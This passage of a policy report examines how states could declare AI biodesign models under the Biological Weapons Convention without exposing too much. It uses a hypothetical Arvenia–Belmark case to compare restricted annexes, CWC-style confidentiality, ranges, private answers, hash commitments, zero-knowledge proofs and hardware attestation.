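Restricting Ukraine's reports to states parties would not have protected the country, because Russia is a state party and could still have read them. Russia also drew most of its material from elsewhere and, by its own account, used captured documents and information missing from the reports. An omission can be more useful to an accuser than an entry, because the accuser can claim anything about what was left out.

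A public entry made before the war might have helped a little. If Ukraine had described the projects and their American funding in a dated report that anyone could read, it could have pointed to that report when Russia claimed to have uncovered a secret. Russia would probably have made other accusations, but journalists and officials in countries that abstained could have checked that one claim themselves. Instead, Russia made its accusations in public, while delegates heard the fullest answers in closed sessions. The meeting's official documents did go online, but few people outside the field would have looked for them.

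Disclosure also carries a risk. Some experts in the Johns Hopkins study feared that if states had to list their military biological work abroad, others would use the lists to vilify legitimate cooperation, and that poorer countries would suffer most. One was interested in the information in principle but worried that someone would distort it to spread disinformation. An AI entry that named foreign partners could be misused in the same way. Restricting the declaration to states parties would only slow this down, since a hostile state party could quote from it.

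States can also make accusations without a report to base them on. In August 2025, Belarus raised concerns in the Working Group about Biocity, a large biotechnology park due to open that year in neighboring Lithuania. The Belarusian delegate wanted assurance that no dual-use work could take place there and asked Lithuania to provide information through its CBM reports. Belarus presented this as a constructive request, and it may have been one. Lithuania could answer with a restricted entry, which Belarus could read. If Lithuania expected Belarus to keep raising the matter in public, a public entry would serve it better, because people without access to restricted entries could compare the question with the answer.

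These cases suggest that states should respond to the risk of hostile publicity by wording entries carefully rather than restricting access to them. Arvenia might explain beside the budget figure that the defense ministry pays for its soldiers' vaccines. It could also disclose foreign funding that a rival is likely to discover.

### A public summary with a restricted annex

Several delegations suggested to the Johns Hopkins researchers that states could restrict parts of a report and publish the rest. The ISU currently offers only two settings, public or restricted to states parties, and each applies to the whole report. Arvenia could get much the same result now by filing its full report as restricted and putting a summary on its foreign ministry's website.

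The annex would suit information that Arvenia is willing to let Belmark read but has a specific reason to keep from the public. The name of the company that supplied antibody measurements could meet both conditions. The name of a widely used protein model can go in the summary because Arvenia has no specific reason to keep it from the public. The antibody model's poor score on coronaviruses belongs in neither document because Arvenia is unwilling to let Belmark read it. Without the first condition, officials might treat the annex as a safe place for secrets, which would be worse than having no annex.

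The summary and the annex also have to be consistent. If the summary described the program as civilian but the annex listed the defense ministry's share of the budget, Belmark could publish the discrepancy and accuse Arvenia of deceiving its own people. The summary should be a shorter version of the same account. It should also mention that the annex exists and what kind of information it contains, so that researchers don't assume that details missing from the summary were never declared.

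A restricted annex may attract suspicion if only a few states use one. This would matter less if the form gave every state an annex, including those with nothing to put in it. States would also need to limit what they moved there. If officials could restrict a paragraph themselves but needed a minister's approval to publish it, most of the report would soon end up in the annex. States could instead require officials to give a reason for each item they withheld from the public, such as a contract with a supplier, and to review it every few years.

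Preparing two documents takes more work, and delegates warned in August 2025 that a heavier reporting burden could reduce the number of reports. A country with one university group using a published model has little need for an annex and could make its whole entry public. The mixed option is more useful for a country like Arvenia, which has a nervous neighbor and an institute with defense funding and company data.

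## How could a declaration inform without revealing too much?

A password controls who can open Arvenia's report, but not what Belmark does with the contents. The Chemical Weapons Convention also puts readers under a legal duty of secrecy. Without such a duty, a state can make its entry less precise, delay part of it, or answer questions privately. It can also use cryptography to commit to a detailed record now without sharing it, so that any later changes can be detected if the record is revealed.

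### Secrecy rules for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague check that chemical plants are not making weapons. They can hardly avoid seeing how a plant makes its legitimate products, so states wrote confidentiality rules into the treaty.

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a state can designate the information it supplies as confidential. The OPCW's director-general can also do so if a leak would probably damage that state or the working of the treaty. A policy from the OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels by the harm a leak could do.

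| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | Routine correspondence, less sensitive declarations |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, inspection reports |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage, for example to national security or trade secrets | Results from samples, site plans, customer lists |

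Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state chooses the classification level of the information it supplies, and the OPCW can't change that level without the state's written consent. The state can also set a date on which the classification ends. It may not use secrecy to conceal a breach of the convention.

States parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely receive one another's declarations, even those with the highest classification, because they need them to judge whether others are complying. A rival can therefore read a classified declaration, but the classification determines how carefully readers must store and handle it. Among the staff of the OPCW, which implements the convention, only people who need the information for their work may see it.

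Much of the most sensitive material never reaches other governments. Inspectors may see a site plan or a customer list during a visit, but these can stay locked up at the plant, and the inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If the BWC worked this way, Belmark could receive the first three levels of the specimen entry while an international inspector examined the antibody model's test results. The inspector could confirm that the results matched the program's stated purpose without telling Belmark about the poor score on coronaviruses.

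The CWC also limits what governments can do with the declarations they receive. They must protect the information according to its level of confidentiality, use it only in connection with their rights and duties under the treaty, and explain on request how they handle it. Belmark would break the treaty if it quoted a confidential declaration in a press campaign against Arvenia.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory. If a state alleges a leak, the director-general must promptly investigate. The director-general can discipline the employee responsible and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers cases that involve both a state and the organization.

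These rules are stricter for staff than for governments. The Annex provides for punishing an employee who leaks, but sets no penalty for a state that does. The OPCW also accepts no liability for its employees' breaches, so a company could not claim its losses from the OPCW if one of them leaked its process.

### The draft BWC protocol

The BWC protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have brought similar rules to biology. It would have created an organization whose inspectors were to work as unintrusively as possible and request only the information they needed. A 2000 draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the protocol, has an annex on handling confidential information and on secrecy conditions for staff. The final draft kept such an annex and also required observers of an investigation, and the states that sent them, to protect what the observers learned.

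The draft protected secrets partly by limiting what had to be declared. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), a favorable evaluation from the last months of the talks, describes several of these limits. Certain biodefense facilities would have reported a range for the total quantity of biological material they held. A biodefense program consisting of one person who followed the scientific literature would not have had to declare anything.

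The organization could have made at most 120 visits a year worldwide. On a routine visit, the host would have decided how much the visitors saw inside the building. Even in an investigation of a suspected breach, the host would have negotiated access with the team and had the final say. These limits would have strongly protected an honest vaccine institute, but they would also have protected a weapons program.

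Any state that was a year late with its first declarations, or six months late with its yearly ones, would have lost access to other states' declarations. No such rule applies to CBM reports, so a state party that has never submitted one can still register to read the restricted reports of those that have. A similar rule today would make Belmark give some information in return for Arvenia's, but it would mostly shut out poorer countries with too few staff to write a report. Russia has submitted a CBM report every year since 1987, so it would keep its access.

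### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors answer a particular question while the host protects unrelated secrets. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which one state requests because it suspects another, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

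Some of these methods would work badly for a biodesign model. Logging off the computers, for example, would hide the model from inspectors who had come to examine it. The host would instead have to let them run a narrow query on the computer.

Suppose Belmark doubts that the Arvenian institute excluded human-infecting viruses from its genome model's training data. International inspectors could bring a program that compares the data with a list of such viruses. They would run it on one of the institute's machines, disconnected from any network, and take away only the answer "match" or "no match", without seeing the data.

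The inspectors could also check a random sample by hand. If the institute had 10,000 data files and 1 percent contained forbidden sequences, a sample of 100 files would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one such file. If 5 percent did, the chance would be over 99 percent. A small amount of hidden data could easily escape this check, although it would usually add less to the model's capabilities.

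It is harder to show that the files on the machine are the ones the model learned from. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Stiefel, Essix and colleagues, 2025), a study for NTI, suggests that inspectors look at digital traces such as earlier versions of datasets, log files and records of requests to cloud-based AI services. An institute would find it harder to forge all of these consistently than to swap one folder of data. But the inspectors would still be examining only the model the institute had shown them.

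### What the BWC lacks

The BWC has no inspectors to whom Arvenia could show such things. Stiefel and colleagues note that the OPCW is more than 100 times as large as the ISU, whose four people could not examine AI models even if states gave them the authority.

The convention also has no binding secrecy rules. A government that opens a restricted confidence-building measure (CBM) report decides how to store it, which officials may see it and whether to quote it. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) argue in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI study, that the lack of shared rules makes states' practices hard to compare and can reduce confidence even among states that comply.

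Stiefel and colleagues suggest storing transparency data in a neutral repository, preferably run by an international organization so that no single state controls it. States would agree who could use the data and on what terms, and might also give access to vetted outside organizations. The repository would be an obvious target for spies, because one break-in could expose many countries. Without secrecy rules and security staff, it would be unsuitable for anything more sensitive than today's reports.

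The NTI study recommends strengthening the ISU in steps, with a full implementation organization as the eventual goal. It predicts that any new legally binding measure would face major obstacles. In the meantime, a review conference could adopt a political commitment not to quote restricted reports in public without the consent of the state that submitted them. Nobody could enforce it, but a state whose report was used in a propaganda campaign could point out that the commitment had been broken.

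### Broad categories and ranges

For now, Arvenia has to protect itself mainly by choosing what it declares, when and to whom. Each of these methods makes the declaration somewhat less reassuring to other states.

| Method | What Arvenia does | Risk removed | Reassurance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | Writes "respiratory viruses" instead of naming influenza viruses and coronaviruses | Attackers can't see which viruses the data leaves out | Belmark can't see which viruses it includes |
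| Range | Gives its budget as 8 to 16 million euros | Belmark has no exact figure to match | Modest growth stays hidden |
| Delayed release | Publishes test results after three years | Attackers learn of an old weakness, which Arvenia may have fixed | The results don't help with Belmark's present suspicions |
| Private answer | Tells only Belmark what the six military staff do | Other countries and the public don't find out | Only Belmark learns the answer |

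A broad category works best at level 4, where the names of organisms can expose gaps in biodefense. It has to include enough organisms that a reader can't easily pick out the real ones. If only three viruses fit the description, a reader already has a short list and can narrow it further with the institute's published papers. A label as broad as "pathogens" would hide the gap, but Belmark would learn almost nothing from it about what the models are for.

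Stiefel and colleagues suggest replacing some of the open text in CBM forms with checkboxes, mainly to save officials' time. For AI, checkboxes could also make a lie easier to recognize, because a "no" to "Was any genome model trained on viruses that infect humans?" is harder to explain away than a vague sentence about "public health applications". The boxes should cover kinds of work rather than individual agents, because unticked agents would reveal gaps in a state's work.

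The questions on a form can also reveal sensitive information. Some experts the NTI team consulted worried that an agreed description of a modern weapons program could be a manual for building one, or a guide to what a secret program should avoid. Similarly, a state that knew exactly which models an AI form covered could design its secret work to fall just outside the definition.

Negotiators have long disagreed about how much detail to require. In the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997), a proposed rule on describing biodefense programs still listed "detailed" and "brief" as alternatives. As a compromise on numbers, the same report proposed that a facility declare which of several ranges its total fermenter capacity fell within.

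Reporting a budget as a wide range can hide large increases. With a range of 10 to 50 million euros, Arvenia's spending could more than triple from 14 million without changing the declaration. Ranges whose upper limit is twice the lower one (8 to 16, 16 to 32 and so on) are better, because any doubling moves the figure into a higher range. But a small rise from 15 to 17 million also crosses a boundary and may look larger than it is.

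A declaration can be even vaguer about computing hours. If Arvenia reported 100,000 to 1 million processor-hours instead of 200,000, the earlier rough calculation would give between 4 × 10²² and 4 × 10²³ operations. Belmark would lose little reassurance from this wide range, since the exact figure could be the same for a peaceful program and a hostile one. Ranges therefore reduce reassurance the least of the four methods.

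Vague wording in one entry doesn't help if another entry supplies the missing detail. Smith and colleagues propose that governments use AI internally to compare a draft report with earlier ones and flag inconsistencies before an official sends it. The same software could check all the institute's entries together with its published papers for inferences such as the one about Agent 4. It would have to run on a secure government system, because it would collect the facts Arvenia wants to keep apart. When the SIPRI study appeared in March 2026, nobody had used AI tools to support BWC reporting.

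### Delay and private answers

Delaying publication suits information that becomes less dangerous over time, such as the antibody model's poor score on coronaviruses, which matters less once the institute has replaced the model. But Belmark wants to know what Arvenia is doing now, and a 2026 score published in 2029 would mainly help it judge whether Arvenia's earlier statements had been honest.

The state should choose the release date in advance, as the CWC's policy allows. If officials could decide each year whether a result was still sensitive, they would be tempted to keep postponing the embarrassing ones. If Arvenia instead waited until it had fixed the weakness, its continued silence would suggest that the weakness was still there. A fixed date avoids this signal, though it may arrive before the weakness is fixed. For a weakness that might take ten years to fix, Arvenia should set a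 very late date or leave the result out.

Arvenia can address Belmark's specific concern by answering privately. If Belmark is worried about the six military staff, a diplomat can explain that they test vaccines for soldiers, and Arvenia doesn't have to publish everyone's duties. Arvenia could also ask for an equivalent answer about Belmark's own institute. The 2001 draft would have given a state 20 days to answer a formal request for clarification. States could informally agree on a similar deadline, so that administrative delays wouldn't look like evasion.

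A private answer does not protect Arvenia from Belmark itself. It also leaves other neighbors uninformed, and they may wonder what the two governments are discussing. If Arvenia answers only orally, Belmark will find it harder to prove later that the answer was false. A short written reply would put Arvenia's account on record while keeping it between the two countries.

A state can also show visitors what it would not put in writing. According to Stiefel and colleagues, 43 states parties have taken part in six voluntary peer review exercises, beginning with a French pilot in 2013. The host controls the subject, the access and the use of the results, which makes it easier to agree to a visit, but critics have called these exercises largely illusory. Arvenia might best use such a visit by letting foreign scientists choose a few queries for the antibody model and watch it run them.

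### Fixing a record without showing it

Arvenia could also write a complete record of its models, data and tests, keep it secret, and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. This is a short code that would later reveal any change to the record. The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). If someone changes one comma in the file, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code.

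The procedure would have five steps:

1. The institute writes its detailed record for the year.
2. It generates a long random number and adds it to the record.
3. It hashes the record and the number together, and Arvenia prints the resulting code in its CBM report.
4. Arvenia locks away the record and the number.
5. If Belmark later challenges Arvenia, it receives both, hashes them itself and compares the result with the printed code.

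In symbols, the code is H(r, m), where H is the hash function, r is the random number and m is the record.

Without the random number, Belmark could sometimes guess the record. Suppose the record consisted only of the sentence "The model's score on coronaviruses is 58 percent." Belmark could write out the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100, hash all 101 versions and see which one matched. An ordinary computer would do this in a fraction of a second. With a random number of 256 binary digits, Belmark would have to try each version with about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers, which no computer could do. Using a new random number every year also keeps Belmark from learning whether the record has changed, since the same record would otherwise produce the same code.

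Belmark may need to see only one fact. Arvenia can prepare for this by giving each line of the record its own random number and code, then hashing all the codes into one master code for the CBM report. To reveal the line on the genome model's data, Arvenia would give Belmark that line, its random number and the codes of the other lines. Belmark could then recompute the master code without learning the score on coronaviruses.

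Smith and colleagues propose something similar for CBM reports and their supporting documents. Time-stamped hashes of the files would go on a permissioned ledger, a shared database that only approved members can read or add to. The files themselves would stay under national control. This would help a ministry prove which version of a document existed on a given date, even after its staff changed. Nobody had used such a ledger for BWC reporting by March 2026.

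A ledger may be unnecessary for one code a year. Every state party can keep its own copy of Arvenia's report, so Arvenia couldn't replace the code later without being noticed. A ledger becomes more useful if states want to track many documents or don't trust the ISU's website. It also needs enough members to be worth running. The SIPRI study mentions TradeLens, a ledger for shipping companies created by Maersk and IBM, which failed partly because too few others supported it.

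Even the codes can reveal information. Smith and colleagues warn that a secret record's metadata, such as its date and label, may be sensitive. If Arvenia filed a new code whenever it trained a model, Belmark could count the models. Arvenia should instead file one code on the same day each year, whether or not anything has changed.

### What opening the record would prove

When Arvenia opens the record, Belmark learns that nobody has altered it since the report came out, so even if the challenge comes years later, Arvenia can't have made up the record in response. Suppose Belmark has discovered a model that Arvenia never mentioned in public and asks to see that year's record. In the earlier example, finding an undeclared model raised Belmark's estimate of the chance that Arvenia is hostile from 16 to 43 percent.

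The estimate should rise just as much here if the model is missing from the record, and fall to about 11 percent, on the same assumptions, if the model is there. Arvenia therefore gets much of the benefit of having gone on record without telling 189 governments about the model. Belmark should ask for the record before saying what it has found, because otherwise Arvenia will know whether it is safe to open the record.

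A hostile state can refuse to open a record that would contradict the evidence. The method therefore works better if states agree beforehand when they must open a record and treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion. But an honest state that had lost its random number could not open its record either, and would also come under suspicion. Losing the number is a real danger in ministries where the responsible official changes every year or two, so Arvenia would need to keep secure copies of it in more than one place.

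The code doesn't prove that the record is true or complete. If the institute falsely wrote in 2027 that it had excluded dangerous viruses from its data, the code would still match the record. A secret model at another institute would not appear in the record at all. A state could also prepare two records, one innocent and one closer to the truth, file a code for each, and later reveal whichever record suited it. States could prevent this double filing by allowing only one master code a year.

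### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a color-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they differ in color. The man puts the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. If the friend can see the colors, she can always tell whether he swapped them. If she is bluffing, she has a 50 percent chance of guessing right each time, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The man ends up convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

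Cryptographers can do the same for calculations on secret files. Arvenia would first commit to its training data. It would then translate the statement "no sequence in this data matches any virus on the following list" into a very long series of arithmetic checks and produce a proof that every check passed. Belmark could verify the proof on its own computer and learn that the statement was true of the committed data, without seeing any of the sequences.

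Arvenia can prove only an exact statement, such as "no sequence matches this list", and not a general one like "the program is peaceful". Arvenia and Belmark must also be able to share the list safely. The proof covers only the file that Arvenia committed to, which may not be the file used to train the model. To show that they are the same, Arvenia would also have to prove that it trained the model as described.

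Proving how a model was trained takes a lot of computation, because the proof has to cover the arithmetic of every training step. A 2024 paper on a system called Kaizen reported proofs of training for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Each step used 16 images and took about 15 minutes to prove. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the largest version of Evo 2 has 4,000 times as many parameters as that network.

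Proofs about running a finished model are more practical because they cover one use of the model rather than its whole training. In 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois presented ZKTorch, which could prove a single run of a language model with 6 billion parameters in tens of minutes. With this kind of proof, Arvenia could show that a declared test score came from the model it had committed to, without giving Belmark the model. A test with thousands of questions would still take a lot of computing. Neither system was built for biology, but the arithmetic inside a protein model is similar.

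A proof covers only the files Arvenia chooses to commit to, and Arvenia can leave out the worrying ones. Better proofs would therefore not help Belmark discover a second model that Arvenia had left out.

### Attested training records

Arvenia could have the computer sign a record of what it did instead of proving every calculation. Some processors contain a secret key, installed by the manufacturer, and a protected area where they can run a program without outside interference. The processor hashes the program and the data, runs the program, and signs the hashes and the result together in a statement called an attestation. Belmark could check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and learn that a particular program had trained a particular model on data with a particular hash.

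Attestation slows computation far less than a zero-knowledge proof, so it can handle much larger models. In 2025, a team led from the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, a family of language models from Meta, inside such protected areas. The model's owner did not have to show it to the tester, who did not have to reveal the questions in advance. The same arrangement could support a level 5 declaration, with a neutral laboratory supplying the antibody questions and the attestation reporting only that the model had passed an agreed mark.

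Belmark has to trust the manufacturer, which may be a company in a rival country, and trust that nobody has tampered with the processor. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack on recent server processors from Intel and AMD. With less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the machine, they extracted keys that would let them forge attestations. Companies mostly use this technology to protect data from outsiders or from a cloud provider. In a declaration, it would have to withstand tampering by the owner of the building, who has unlimited physical access and a government's budget. The BWC has no inspectors who could seal the machines.

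Records kept by an outside company would be harder for Arvenia to forge. Stiefel and colleagues suggest that request logs from companies that provide AI models online could help clarify what a laboratory is working on. But these logs can contain the biological sequences scientists submit, so handing them over would reveal more than level 5 of the specimen entry does. They also would not cover anything the Arvenian institute ran on its own 64 processors.

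To rule out an undeclared model, Belmark would need an account of all the computing that Arvenia could have used. Suppose the institute produced genuine attestations for 95 percent of its processors' time. Running all year, 64 processors provide about 560,000 processor-hours, so about 28,000 would remain unexplained. At the rate assumed earlier, that is enough for about 10²² operations, well within the range that Epoch AI estimated for published biology models. Adapting an existing model could take much less computing, and Arvenia could do it on an undeclared machine.
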